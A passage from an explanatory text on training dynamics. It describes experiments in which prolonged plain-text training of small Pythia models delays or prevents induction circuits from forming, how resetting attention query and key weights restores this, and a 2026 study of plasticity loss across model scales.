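How long a part takes to form also depends on what the network has already learned. Dong trained 70-million-parameter Pythia models without an induction circuit on plain text for varying lengths of time, then switched to data with many repeated passages. When the switch was immediate, induction formed after about 506 steps. After 600 or 1,200 steps of plain text, it took about 1,110 steps. After 3,600 steps of plain text, it did not form within another 4,400 steps. The validation loss fell smoothly throughout the plain-text training, with no sign that induction would later form more slowly or fail to form.

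During the plain-text training, attention heads concentrated on fewer positions. Dong therefore suspected that few heads were still free to take on a new pattern, and tested this by giving selected weights of six aged models new random values. A head's query and key weights determine where it attends, while its value and output weights determine what it passes on:

| Weights reset | Models that then formed the circuit |
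|---|---|
| None | 0 of 6 |
| Query and key | 6 of 6 |
| Value and output | 0 of 6 |
| All attention weights | 6 of 6 |

A random start therefore worked better than the attention patterns that training had produced. This is similar to the earlier calculation, in which parts shrink before they become useful, but here it was enough that the weights strongly favored a different pattern, even if they were not small.

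Aged models could still form the circuit without a reset if repeated passages made up enough of the data. Doubling the share of repeats did not rescue three aged models. In a finer test, no circuit formed when repeats made up 60 to 69 per cent of the data, but one formed in two of three models at 71 per cent and in both models at 72 per cent or more. Larger models also stayed trainable for longer. The limit was about 3,200 steps of plain text at 70 million parameters, more than 6,000 at 160 million and more than 8,000 at 410 million. These figures come from small experiments that used far less text per step than ordinary pretraining, so they do not establish the limit for full-scale models.

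In a smaller artificial task, long training on other data mostly delayed the target circuit. After 40,000 steps on other skills, five of six runs still formed it, with a median wait of 4,500 steps. Resetting the query and key weights cut the median to 1,050 steps, while resetting the value and output weights raised it to 7,900. A short period of training on other skills helped. After 1,000 steps of it, all six runs formed the circuit, with a median wait of 1,500 steps, compared with four of six runs and a median of 2,850 steps without it. Dong attributes this to attention heads that formed during the earlier training and that the new circuit could use.

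Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, found a milder decline over much longer training. They trained models of 5 to 314 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each per cycle. After every cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. The two smallest models got worse straight after the first cycle. An 83-million-parameter model got worse only after the seventh, and the largest improved by more than 1.5 per cent before it began to decline.

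The decline also appeared when the mixture of languages stayed the same throughout training, so it does not require a sudden change of data. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured the average loss on a new language, which does not show whether any particular circuit failed to form. They found attention heads that had collapsed into fixed patterns, as Dong's explanation would suggest, but they also found growing weights and inactive neurons, and could not identify a single cause.
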